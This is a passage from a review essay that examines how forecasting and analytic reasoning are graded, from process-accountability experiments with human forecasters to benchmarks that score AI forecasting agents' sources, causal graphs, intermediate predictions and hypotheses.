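This could matter a great deal, because the forecast alone helps predict accuracy. If the crowd's forecast $c$ is exactly the right probability, a forecast of $f$ has an expected Brier score $(f-c)^2$ worse than the crowd's. When the crowd's forecast is 0.30, that difference is 0.01 for a forecast of 0.40 and 0.42 for a forecast of 0.95. GPT-4o didn't see the crowd's forecast, but it saw the question and could recognize that 95% was a bold answer. A marker that only detected bold answers would predict accuracy without using the explanation at all.

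Extreme Confidence is the pattern that raters were most likely to miss because they could not see the forecasters' probabilities. Its definition includes calling an outcome nearly certain, which a forecaster does by giving a probability of 98%. When the researchers predicted accuracy and human ratings from the same patterns, Extreme Confidence had the largest weight of any pattern for accuracy and almost none for the ratings. They conclude that raters paid too little attention to overconfidence, but its most direct sign is the probability, which the raters could not see. Forecast and Rationale Align, which has the largest positive weight in the composite, can't be scored without the probability either.

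The researchers tried six variations of the prompt. They shuffled the patterns, changed how the model reported its scores, dropped the request for a short summary, and switched to a two-point scale. None of the six withheld the probability, and none of the reported regressions controls for it. When GPT-4o scored each pattern separately in another test, it found clear misalignment between forecast and rationale in 497 of 500 cases, but it found nowhere near as many when it scored all sixty patterns together. How the model scores misalignment evidently depends a lot on the rest of the prompt, which is worrying because this pattern carries weight in the composite.

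The same problem affects the comparison with older text methods, because those use only the words. In ACE, the two measures that ignore the forecast number reach .06 and .07 per forecast, and the one that includes it reaches .19 to .23. This gap is consistent with much of the advantage coming from the number, but it could also be a coincidence, since word counts are crude and the human ratings were never fitted to accuracy. The later dataset can't resolve this, because the paper doesn't report whether its raters saw the forecasts. For whole forecasters, the words are clearly informative, since the older methods reach .39 without any numbers.

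Someone could check this directly with little effort by scoring the rationales again with the probability removed, leaving out the patterns that need it, and seeing how much of the .19 remains. They could also test how well the probability predicts accuracy by itself. If the goal is only to decide which forecasts to trust, using the probability is fair, because a decision-maker would normally have it. But as a measure of explanation quality, the .19 should count as an upper estimate until someone has run these checks.

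### Rewarding forecasters for their process

Even a clean correlation wouldn't show that adopting these habits makes a forecaster more accurate. ACE offers two experiments that bear on this.

An appendix to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* analyses a course in probabilistic reasoning to which the ACE tournament randomly assigned some newcomers. The 214 trained forecasters scored higher than 199 untrained ones on five markers, including Statistical Reasoning, even after the researchers allowed for the trained group's longer rationales. Yet the two groups were almost equally accurate (−0.12 and −0.13 on the per-forecaster measure). The trained group was considerably more accurate in one of the three seasons, but that difference could have been chance. These results show that people's marker scores can rise without a detectable gain in accuracy. They aren't evidence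 that the course was useless, since other analyses of ACE found that training improved accuracy.

In the second experiment, Chang and colleagues taught the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines to 1,850 people at the start of the final season, then randomly assigned them to be judged only on accuracy, only on process, or on both equally (the hybrid group). The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as forecasting often and including links. The other half came from usefulness ratings by other forecasters, who couldn't see the probabilities. This was the same rating system whose scores closely tracked length.

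The researchers averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. They used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, twice the usual range for yes-or-no questions. The outcome group scored 0.28, the hybrid group 0.30 and the process group 0.33. The outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group did about as well as those in the outcome group.

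Across all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more were also more accurate. But the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. Perhaps careful forecasters had been choosing the guidelines that suited each question, and the reward discouraged them from doing so.

Differences in feedback could also explain the result. The outcome group received accuracy scores as questions resolved, about three times a month, while the process group learned how the questions turned out but got its detailed Brier scores only after the season ended. Because the groups differed in both goals and feedback, the experiment can't show which made the difference.

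Process accountability made explanations more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after viewing a rationale from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. When they did, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group the rationale came from. Hybrid accountability looks like a good compromise for an organization that wants its forecasters to learn from one another, because it kept most of the gain in persuasiveness and lost little accuracy.

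Results from other tasks suggest that whether accountability helps or hurts depends on how predictable or complicated the task is. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgments from several cues. Process accountability improved judgments more than outcome accountability did on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, reports that accountability generally didn't help on tasks with a large element of chance, and sometimes made performance worse.

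### From short rationales to machine traces

The human forecasters in these studies wrote short rationales because answering many questions left little time to explain each forecast. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, a forum post whose authors promote their own platform, points out that tournaments need many questions to identify the best forecasters statistically. Few people can spend ten hours on each of thirty or more questions.

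A 35-word rationale omits most of what the forecaster considered. The marker closest to premature commitment is *Confirmation Bias*, which applies when a forecaster favours one outcome and presents evidence for it without looking for evidence for the others. It was associated with lower accuracy, both per forecast and per forecaster. But a forecaster who studied the contrary evidence and then wrote down only the winning argument would get the same mark as one who never looked. An AI's trace, which includes its searches and their results, could often distinguish the two cases. The markers are also of little use for studying revision, because the team kept only first rationales. It excluded later ones because they tended to be procedural and often just noted that time had passed.

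The markers would probably fail on machine traces without adaptation, partly because the traces are much longer. Rationales in the main sample averaged 60 words and 10.7 patterns, while the longer ones in the human-rated sample averaged 133 words and 13.5 patterns. A trace of several thousand words is likely to include a base rate, a counterargument and some hedging. If nearly every trace scores 2 on a pattern, that pattern can't distinguish good forecasts from bad ones. A scorer would have to judge whether the base rate affected the forecast, which is much harder than checking whether the trace mentions one.

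A pattern in human forecasters' rationales may also mean something different in a language model's. Looking up a base rate, or how often similar events have happened, takes a person some effort, so a rationale that mentions one may simply identify a careful forecaster. For a language model, mentioning a base rate takes almost no computation.

Some of the patterns of most interest in a machine's work were too rare in ACE to test. Fewer than 1% of the human rationales assessed a source's reliability, tested how sensitive a conclusion was to its assumptions, or broke a problem into parts and estimated each one. A research agent with a search tool can do these things routinely, and doing them may well improve its forecasts, but the human data provide no evidence either way.

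The markers also barely separate one forecast from another at the top of the scale, and AI forecasters that rival the best people may produce mostly rationales in that range. The markers are probably most promising as a screen for obvious failures, such as a final probability that contradicts the reasoning before it. Even for that, an evaluator should refit the weights on resolved forecasts by AI systems and score the traces twice, once with the probability visible and once with it hidden.

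## Benchmarks that score the reasoning of forecasting agents

Researchers can record every search an AI forecaster makes, hide some of the evidence, and rerun the agent on the same question, all of which were impossible with the volunteers in a forecasting tournament. But to score the reasoning, they still need a standard for good reasoning on that question, and the benchmarks differ mainly in where they get that standard.

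### A replayed past and three scores

*WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) bases its grading standard on hindsight. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions, 97 from Polymarket and 248 that a language model wrote from news articles, along with 14,141 dated articles. Most of the questions are yes-or-no, but some require a quantity, a date or a choice between several options.

Each test starts from a simulated date, usually halfway between the day the question opened and the day it resolved. When the agent searches, a filter called the Temporal Gateway lets through only records from before that date. The agent then submits an answer with a probability, its sources and a rationale. In some settings it also submits a *causal graph*, a set of dated events joined by arrows from causes to effects. The outcome is already known, so the researchers can score the forecast immediately,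 and anyone can repeat the run later with the same evidence. The gateway can't block what a model remembers from training, so the researchers drop any question that opened before the model's knowledge cutoff.

LLM agents build the answer key. One agent reads articles published up to the resolution date and explains how the outcome came about. Another turns the explanation into a graph of more than ten dated events, supported by at least twenty articles. It scores each event from 0 to 1 on magnitude (how strongly the event pushed the outcome one way or the other) and on confidence. The five events with the highest magnitude times confidence are the *key events*.

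Chi and colleagues then report three separate scores. The outcome score is accuracy, with Brier and logarithmic scores alongside it. The score for sources is *source precision*,

$$\text{SrcP} = \frac{|C \cap C^H|}{|C|},$$

where $C$ is the set of articles the agent cited or opened and $C^H$ is the set in the answer key. The score for reasoning is *key-event recall*,

$$\text{KER} = \frac{\text{number of key events matched in the agent's graph}}{\text{number of key events}}.$$

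An event in the agent's graph matches a key event if their wording is similar enough and their dates are no more than seven days apart.

Suppose the question is whether a city council will approve a stadium by June 30, and the simulated date is April 1. The agent cites five articles, and three of them are in the answer key, so source precision is 3/5, or 60%. The five key events are a loan to the developer (March 10), a favourable poll (March 20), a councillor's change of mind (May 12), the end of a lawsuit (June 2) and a cut in the subsidy (June 18). The agent's graph contains three events. The agent dates the loan March 12, which is close enough to match. It dates the poll March 5, when the interviews began, and this doesn't match because it is fifteen days off. The third event, a protest at city hall, isn't a key event. Only one of the five key events is matched, so key-event recall is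 1/5, or 20%.

### Search helped and graphs did not

The main experiment used six models and 120 of the questions. After the researchers removed questions that a model might remember, 525 model-question pairs remained. The table gives averages over those pairs.

| Setting | Accuracy | Source precision | Key-event recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 58.7% | – | – |
| Causal graph, no search | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
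| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and causal graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and causal graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web access | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but requiring agents to build a graph as well lowered it by about four. All six models had worse Brier scores with search and a graph than with search alone, though for GPT-5.4 the difference was only 0.001. Chi and colleagues suggest that a graph helps an agent identify events but doesn't help it weigh them or turn them into a probability. Building the graph may also have taken effort away from the research, since source precision fell too.

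A recall of 9.8% means that the agents found about one in ten key events. The last row of the table suggests that this low figure is due more to the measure than to the agents. With live web access, agents could presumably look up many of the results, and they answered 88.8% of questions correctly, yet their recall was still only 10.5%. Part of the reason is that the measure matched events by word overlap. When the researchers compared meaning instead, recall with search and a graph rose from 9.8% to 14.2%. The order of the settings stayed the same, so key-event recall may be usable for comparing settings, but its absolute level is hard to interpret.

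Correct forecasts had somewhat better process scores than incorrect ones. With search and a graph, recall was 10.8% for correct forecasts and 8.0% for incorrect ones, a difference of one key event in every seven forecasts. Source precision differed much more, at 62.6% and 48.0%. But with search alone, source precision was nearly the same for correct and incorrect forecasts (63.7% and 61.5%), as was recall with a graph but no search (5.1% and 4.7%). Chi and colleagues conclude that grounding matters most when an agent builds its graph from evidence that was available at the time.

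One large gap is weak evidence for this conclusion. The difference in source precision ranged from 29 points in favour of correct forecasts for Gemini 3 Pro to 4 points in favour of incorrect ones for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The questions could also explain the difference, because heavy press coverage of an event would make it easier for an agent both to forecast the result and to find articles in the answer key. Comparing different models' correct and incorrect forecasts on the same question would remove that explanation.

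### Sound reasoning that hindsight marks down

In the stadium example, three of the five key events happened after April 1, so even a perfect account of the evidence available that day would score only 40%. To score higher, the agent would have to predict later events and date each to within a week. The formula counts key events even if they happen after the simulated date. Recall rose from 9.8% to 14.4% when the researchers moved that date to the day before resolution, by which time more of the key events had happened.

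Hindsight also affects which events count as key, even among those the agent could have seen, because the model that assigns the magnitudes has access to the result. If the council approves the stadium, the loan looks decisive, but if the council rejects it, the protest might replace the loan among the key events. An agent that mentioned only the loan would then get a different mark for the same graph. Key-event recall therefore depends partly on luck, which a process score is supposed to remove.

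Source precision is less vulnerable to this. It counts only the articles the agent chose, so an agent doesn't lose marks for failing to cite something that didn't exist yet. But the agent can lose marks for a good article, because sources are matched by article rather than by content. For example, two newspapers may report the same vote when only one of the two articles is in the answer key.

Chi and colleagues acknowledge these limits, describing the graphs as approximate references rather than the true causes. They keep the three scores separate so that low recall can't lower a good forecast's score. They also paid people to check 492 events from the graphs. The checkers accepted 336 (68%) and rejected 113 (23%) for factual errors; the other 43 were left unresolved. Of the rejected events, 60 weren't supported by the cited article, 27 had the wrong date and 26 appeared to be made up. If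 key events have errors at the same rate, a set of five contains about one factual error on average. The checkers assessed whether events were real and relevant, but not the magnitudes that determine which ones become key events.

As another safeguard, the researchers compared the graphs with market prices. For 75% of 81 Polymarket questions, the events' combined effect was in the same direction as the overall price movement. This is weaker support than it seems, because prices tend to move towards the eventual outcome and the graph's author knew that outcome. In a stricter check of price movements around individual events, the two agreed in 60% of 278 cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. A fairer answer key would include only events from before the simulated date, ranked by someone who didn't know the result.

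### A judge instead of an answer key

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM judge instead of a list of events. Its live benchmark, Prophet Arena, takes questions from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model receives the same news sources and market prices and returns probabilities with a short rationale. The judge scores the reasoning from 1 to 5 on each of five dimensions: choice of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis of that evidence, fit between the reasoning and the probability, and recognition of uncertainty.

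To check the judge, human raters scored 170 predictions with the same rubric in a blinded test. Their scores differed from the judge's by less than 0.5 points on average, out of a maximum possible difference of 4. The table compares the judge's average scores with Brier scores for five models from 2025. The judge's scores come from a random sample of 100 events, so the Brier scores on that sample are the closest comparison.

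| Model | Judge's score (higher is better) | Brier score, 100 events | Brier score, 1,367 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.88 | 0.165 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 0.166 | 0.197 |
| Grok 4 | 3.48 | 0.186 | 0.189 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.41 | 0.173 | 0.194 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.68 | 0.196 | 0.219 |

The judge and the Brier scores agree on the best and worst models. On the 100 events, they differ only in how they order Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. On all 1,367 events, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from second to fourth. The rank correlations are 0.9 and 0.7, but with only five models, a random order would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The human check doesn't settle the order either, because a difference of almost 0.5 between judge and humans would be as large as the gap between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Such a difference wouldn't affect the order if the judge were equally generous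 to every model, but an average over all the predictions can't show whether it was.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash differed most in synthesis, scoring 4.14 and 3.19. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that once models can find and extract evidence, further gains in forecasting depend mostly on higher-order reasoning. But the two models' Brier scores on the 100 events differed by 0.001.

A sample of 100 events is too small to rule out a real difference in accuracy. Letting the models see the market prices may also have hidden a difference. A model that copies the price gets a respectable Brier score whatever it writes in its rationale. Yang and colleagues found that models with prices alone did only slightly worse on average than models with both prices and news. A better test of the judge would hide the prices, so that accuracy depended more on the reasoning.

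### Separating research from judgment

Researchers can also use outcome scores to find which stage of an agent's work is weak. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, presents Bench to the Future 2, a set of 1,417 questions that were open in October 2025 and resolved by the end of that December. Each question comes with an average of about 10,100 web pages saved from the time it was asked. Agents search these pages instead of the live web, so researchers can change one part of the set-up and run the same questions again.

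They first let four models do their own research. Then they gave all four the same research summaries, which another system had prepared, and asked for forecasts without further searching. The table gives the Brier scores.

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

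Opus 4.6 was the best forecaster when it could search, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was better when both had the same evidence. Opus's lead therefore seems to come from finding better information, not from judging it better. The experiment doesn't completely separate the two abilities, since an agent may learn more from reading a full page than from someone else's summary. Giving each model the pages that the others had collected would be a cleaner test. Still, the method needs no rubric or judge, only enough resolved questions to distinguish differences of about 0.02 from noise.

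To study the reasoning, Liptay and colleagues built a stronger forecaster and used it as the standard. On the 1,367 questions that it and the Opus agent both completed, it scored 0.119 and the Opus agent scored 0.130 (lower is better). Gemini 3.1 Pro then read each rationale and ranked the ten items of CHAMPS KNOW, the checklist from the human tournaments, by prominence. Pre-mortems, in which a forecaster asks how the forecast could be wrong, were among the top three items in 38% of the stronger forecaster's rationales, compared with between 4% and 10% for the single-model agents. Other perspectives and rare events were also more prominent in the stronger forecaster's rationales.

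These differences don't show that pre-mortems made the agent more accurate. Its rationales follow a structure that the other agents' don't, and the human experts on the project excluded two checklist items from the main comparison because that structure distorted their scores. The structure could have inflated scores on other items too. The researchers also list averaging several runs and correcting biases in rationales among the ways to improve accuracy. Averaging can improve a forecast without changing the reasoning, and correcting biases would naturally leave a lot of text about how a forecast might be wrong.

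### What experts found in the worst forecasts

Liptay and colleagues also had expert human forecasters check the Opus agent's work for serious errors of judgment. The experts reviewed 130 questions, consisting of the agent's least accurate 5% and the 5% on which it did worst compared with the stronger forecaster. They judged most of the forecasts to be good and found significant strategic errors on 24 questions. The researchers ran the agent twice and kept an error only if it appeared both times, a sensible precaution because repeated runs can differ a lot. When they ran Opus eight times on each of 200 hard questions, its forecasts for 38% of the questions fell on both sides of 50%.

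Some of the errors were in forecasting technique. The agent would show that an extreme version of an event was unlikely and then lower its probability for a milder version too, or rely on a base rate after the process behind it had changed. Sometimes it worked out an excellent forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one. In the other errors, the agent misread the incentives of political or business leaders, or misjudged whether they would do what they had announced.

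One question was whether Nigeria's union of university lecturers would declare a nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and the end of 2025. The union had already begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said the next phase would be total. The agent put the probability at 72%, and at 75% in a second run. At the same press conference, however, the president had said the union would meet again before deciding on an indefinite strike. In its trace, the agent paraphrased this but left it out of its final analysis. The stronger forecaster gave 30%, partly because the negotiations had made progress and the union usually allowed a grace period after a warning strike. The union suspended the strike on October 22 and signed an agreement in December. The Brier scores were 0.52 for the agent's first run and 0.09 for the stronger forecaster.

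Comparing the agent with a better forecaster partly addresses the concern about hindsight, because that forecaster avoided the same mistake without knowing the outcome. But the researchers used the outcomes to select questions on which the better forecaster turned out to be closer, and it may have been lucky on some of them. The 24 errors in 130 questions also don't give the agent's overall error rate. The experts looked only at bad results, so the same kinds of error could be just as common in forecasts that went well.

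### Flawed runs that pick the right side

Chai and colleagues compared reasoning errors with outcomes in 150 traces and found that runs with errors picked the right outcome about as often as runs without. In the errors they verified by hand, agents overstated their evidence, treated forecasting as a search for an existing answer, reasoned illogically, or changed a probability without enough support. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal errors in the process, and therefore argue for training on process scores.

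On that reading, bad reasoning doesn't show up in the outcomes. The study is small enough to make this plausible. Suppose half of the 150 runs had errors and 70% of all runs picked the right side. Even if the runs were independent, the flawed ones would have to be right about 15 percentage points less often than the others for the gap to reach two standard errors, and the runs were not independent, because they shared only 30 outcomes. A harmful effect of ordinary size could easily go unnoticed.

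Counting how often an agent picks the right side is also a poor way to detect some of these errors. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, an agent that forecasts 0.70 and one that overstates its evidence and forecasts 0.95 will both pick the right side 70% of the time, but their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.27. Overstating the evidence usually affects how confident a forecast is more than which side it is on, so the comparison could show no difference even with thousands of questions.

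The other explanation is that the errors didn't matter much. An agent can misread one article and still have four others that support the same conclusion, or it can find the market price and follow it. The discarded earnings estimate in the Campbell's trace was an error of this kind. If most of the errors were like that, a grader who penalized them would only be measuring how neat the reasoning was, and training an agent to avoid them would not improve its forecasts. The checkers may also have missed errors in the runs they labeled clean, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were.

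The result fits both readings, so it can't support a strong claim about either outcomes or process scores. To tell the readings apart, researchers could correct each error, let the agent continue from that point and measure how much its probability changes. Errors that change it a lot are worth scoring even if the first answer was right. Comparing Brier scores within the same question would also help.

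### Intermediate predictions with a known truth

In a simulated world, researchers can check the intermediate events a model predicts as objectively as the final outcome. *CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations trade, form alliances and fight. The benchmark has 475 game worlds and 1,900 points at which a model must make predictions. The game engine records everything, including information hidden from the model, such as how aggressive each civilization is. The answer key therefore includes the events leading up to each outcome, and no one has to reconstruct them.

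For the study of process, five models made predictions in three formats. In one, they reasoned freely. In another, they filled in a table of intermediate states before giving their answer. In the last, they wrote a program that simulated the game, and the researchers ran it with 50 random seeds to get both the intermediate and the final predictions. Li and colleagues scored the intermediate predictions by their skill compared with a simple extension of past trends. In its basic form, skill is

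$$S = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{trend}}},$$

where $L$ is the size of the forecast error. If a model's error is 12 halfway through and the trend's is 10, its skill there is −0.2. If its error at the end is 15 and the trend's is 20, its final skill is 0.25. Someone who saw only the final score would think the model had understood how the game would develop.

This pattern appeared in 4.7% to 9.5% of all predictions, depending on the model and format, and in a higher share of those with good final answers. Some cases are probably due to chance, since a forecast can beat the trend at one point and miss at another without any flaw in the reasoning. In the program format, the same simulation produces both predictions, so a poor middle prediction and a good final one mean that errors cancelled out. In the table format, the model may have filled in the table and then reached its answer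 some other way.

GLM-5.3 was the best of eleven models at forecasting quantities such as a civilization's economy or military strength, but it did no better than chance when Li and colleagues asked the models to rank civilizations on hidden traits such as aggression. A model can evidently forecast well by extending trends, even if it is poor at judging what the actors are like. Extending trends will fail when an actor changes course, and the experts who reviewed the Opus agent's forecasts found many of its errors in this area.

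Models with better intermediate predictions were better at predicting how an intervention, such as a change to a civilization's treasury, would alter the game. This is a correlation across five models, one of which, GPT-5.6 Sol, was tested on only 30 decision points. Sol predicted these effects better with a table than with free reasoning, and better still with a program. Weaker models gained less from the table.

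It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to real events. Overall scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with scores on real forecasting leaderboards, at 0.79 to 0.95, though each comparison covers only four to six models. No similar comparison exists for the intermediate predictions, because nobody keeps a complete record of the real world to check them against.

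## Grading the steps of analytic work

An analyst who has to explain why a payment system failed, or identify who was behind a break-in, may never learn the right answer, so the quality of the work may be all that anyone can grade. Intelligence agencies have long faced this problem, and their grading criteria are an obvious starting point for an AI rubric.

### The US intelligence community's standards

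*ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), governs how US intelligence agencies produce and evaluate analysis. ODNI, which oversees those agencies, established the standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015. Analysis must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine "tradecraft" standards, which work much like a rubric.

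| Standard | What a grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Sources | A description of how good and how credible the sources, data and methods are |
| Uncertainty | How likely each main judgment is, how confident the analyst is, and why |
| Facts and judgments | A clear line between reported information and the analyst's own assumptions and inferences |
| Alternatives | A serious evaluation of other explanations or outcomes |
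| Relevance | Information and implications that the reader can use |
| Argument | Main judgments that follow from the evidence and do not contradict each other |
| Change | Whether the judgment differs from earlier ones, and the reason if it does |
| Accuracy | The most accurate judgment the evidence allows, without dodging difficult calls |
| Visuals | Charts or maps where they make the analysis clearer |

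A grader can apply eight of the nine standards on the day the analyst finishes, all except accuracy, which often can't be checked until much later, if ever. The alternatives standard comes closest to testing for premature commitment, and the change standard comes closest to testing belief revision.

But both apply to the finished text, so an analyst who made up their mind on the first day can still get credit for adding a good paragraph on alternatives on the last day. ODNI also has a rating scale based on the standards, though van Gelder (2019) noted in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* that the document describing it did not appear to be public. Two graders might also give the same text different marks.

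### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts also have techniques for their work, and some leave a record that a grader could check. The best known is the *analysis of competing hypotheses* (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA to counter confirmation bias. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the evidence, then marks each piece of evidence as consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks first, even if another has more evidence for it.

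Suppose a company's payment system fails on a Monday morning.

| Evidence | Faulty update | Attack | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers installed an update ten minutes earlier | C | C | C |
| A server without the update failed too | I | C | C |
| Traffic was normal | C | C | I |
| Adding capacity did not help | C | C | I |
| The logs show no unauthorized login | C | I | C |
| **Inconsistent items** | **1** | **1** | **2** |

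Overload drops behind, and the other two explanations tie. The first row has no effect on the result, because the update is consistent with everything. Yet the timing of the update is probably the best clue in the table. If the update caused the failure, a recent installation is almost certain, say 90% likely. If the cause was an attack, an update in the previous ten minutes would be a coincidence, say 5% likely. By Bayes' rule,

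$$\frac{P(\text{update}\mid E)}{P(\text{attack}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{update})}{P(\text{attack})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{update})}{P(E\mid \text{attack})},$$

so this one fact multiplies the odds in favour of the update by 18. The basic form of ACH reduces that ratio to two identical letters. It also ignores how common each cause is to begin with, and it counts related evidence twice, as the two rows about overload show.

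The most direct test on people is an experiment by Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel, *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (2019). They randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use ACH or not on a problem whose correct probabilities the researchers knew. They found mixed evidence that ACH reduced confirmation bias, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. From written records of the analysts' work, they also found that those trained in ACH had skipped some of its steps. An experiment with fifty people and one task can't rule out benefits elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to give a model marks simply for filling in an ACH matrix.

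### Structured techniques in language models

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced HypoArena, which tests such techniques on AI systems. HypoArena has 988 cases from six fields. Each case started as a finished document by an expert, such as a research paper, an accident report or an engineer's account of an outage. A language model removed the conclusions and left the facts. The system under test reads those facts and proposes hypotheses worth investigating, with support for each.

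Fifteen models did this in a single-pass mode, where they answered directly, and in an agent mode, where they could choose from twelve structured techniques, including ACH, a check of assumptions, devil's advocacy and a pre-mortem. Each technique passed its results to the next.

An LLM judge then compared two submissions on the same case and chose the better one or declared a tie. It judged each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges can favour whichever submission comes first. A statistical model turned the verdicts into ratings. In its standard form, if models $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, the probability that $i$ wins is

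$$\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\theta\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}},$$

where a larger $\theta$ makes ties more common.

Averaged over all six fields, the techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. Kimi K2.5 gained the most, at 88 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most, at 58. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the model, and they found that it was almost unrelated to how strong the model was without the techniques. Their ratings also show a pattern by field.

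| Field | Models that improved (of 15) | Median change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | 12 | +27.4 |
| Financial analysis | 11 | +18.6 |
| IT operations | 10 | +19.9 |
| Machine learning | 5 | −18.8 |
| Social science | 4 | −20.5 |
| Biomedical science | 2 | −33.9 |

The techniques mostly helped with investigations and mostly hurt with science, but the typical effect was small. If the ratings follow the usual chess scale, a 20-point lead means winning about 53 of every 100 comparisons that don't end in a tie.

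The answer format is one likely reason for the pattern. Models could submit any number of hypotheses in the three investigative fields, but only one in the scientific fields. Techniques for generating alternatives are less useful when a model has to discard all but one alternative. Zhong and colleagues describe a related failure, *candidate compression*, in which a model develops several plausible explanations in its intermediate work and then leaves most of them out of its submission. They saw this in several traces but didn't measure how often it happened. Asking for several hypotheses in the scientific fields would show whether the format or the subject makes the difference. Since the models chose their own techniques, the results don't show how well ACH in particular works.

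Software that structures people's work also improves some parts of it and not others. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, randomly assigned 800 people to prepare for a humanitarian negotiation with different kinds of AI help or none. Interfaces built around a professional checklist led to more complete preparation than an ordinary chatbot did, but they did not improve coverage of the risks in a proposed package of terms. Participants also rarely asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis.

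### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The HypoArena judge also scored each submission separately, from 1 to 5, on up to six dimensions. Three cover whether each hypothesis is grounded in the facts, goes beyond restating them and has adequate support. The others cover the set as a whole, including its breadth and whether the hypotheses really differ.

Nearly all the models scored well on the rubric. In the scientific fields, 95% to 98% of scores were 4 or higher, and in every field the models' averages fell within one point of each other. The pairwise ratings were spread over 345 to 490 points. Zhong and colleagues treat this as evidence that comparisons distinguish models more finely, and divide the pairwise spread by the rubric spread to get a "compression ratio" of at least 430. That ratio doesn't mean much, because rating points and rubric points are different units. A narrow spread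 of scores can still separate models reliably if the scores vary little by chance. The high rubric scores are a better argument for comparisons, since a judge that gives almost every submission top marks has little room to reward a better one.

The two methods also produced different rankings. The hypotheses derived from the original expert documents ranked eighth of 31 entries in the pairwise comparisons but first on the rubric. The judges' instructions may partly explain this, because the pairwise judge was instructed to prefer a few well-grounded hypotheses to many loose ones, whereas the rubric scored breadth separately.

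Human experts made 1,500 pairwise comparisons in three of the fields, and their overall ranking of the models was close to the judge's. Agreement varied by field, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, and a value of 0.53 means that the experts and the judge put roughly three in four pairs of models in the same order.

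When Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparisons with a second LLM judge, the two judges' model rankings had a correlation of 0.92, but the judges gave the same verdict on only 66% of individual comparisons. The method therefore looks reasonable for ranking models over hundreds of cases, but much weaker for deciding which of two particular analyses is better.

### From triage to report

To find where an analysis goes wrong, an evaluator has to examine the work that comes before the final submission. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models separately on each stage of the work of a Microsoft team that turns public reports of cyberattacks into intelligence for customers. The team first decides which articles deserve attention (triage), then searches for more information, and finally drafts a report. The models tested are now old. They were GPT-4o, o3-mini and two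 fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and its smaller variant.

In triage, the models accepted almost all the relevant articles but also many irrelevant ones. The published rates imply that GPT-4o, given short descriptions, accepted 98 of 99 relevant articles and 175 that the experts had rejected. Given the full articles, it accepted all 99 relevant ones and 227 irrelevant ones. All four models had lower precision (the share of accepted articles that were relevant) with the full articles than with the short descriptions.

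In the search stage, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages per incident that added something to the original article, and o3-mini found 3.0. The fine-tuned models found fewer than 0.4. An LLM judge counted a page if it contained any new concrete detail, so the score reflects the amount of new information more than its importance. It also doesn't show which important pages a model missed.

Quality varied most in the drafting stage. The table gives the results for o3-mini.

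| Drafting task | Result |
|---|---|
| Extracting technical indicators, such as malicious addresses | 85% of those listed were correct |
| Identifying the attackers' techniques | 35% of those listed were correct, and it found 18% of those the experts had listed |
| Describing the attackers | Clarity 4.8 out of 5, accuracy 3.7, attribution to sources 3.0 |
| Explaining the root cause | Clarity 4.8, accuracy 4.6, attribution 4.4 |

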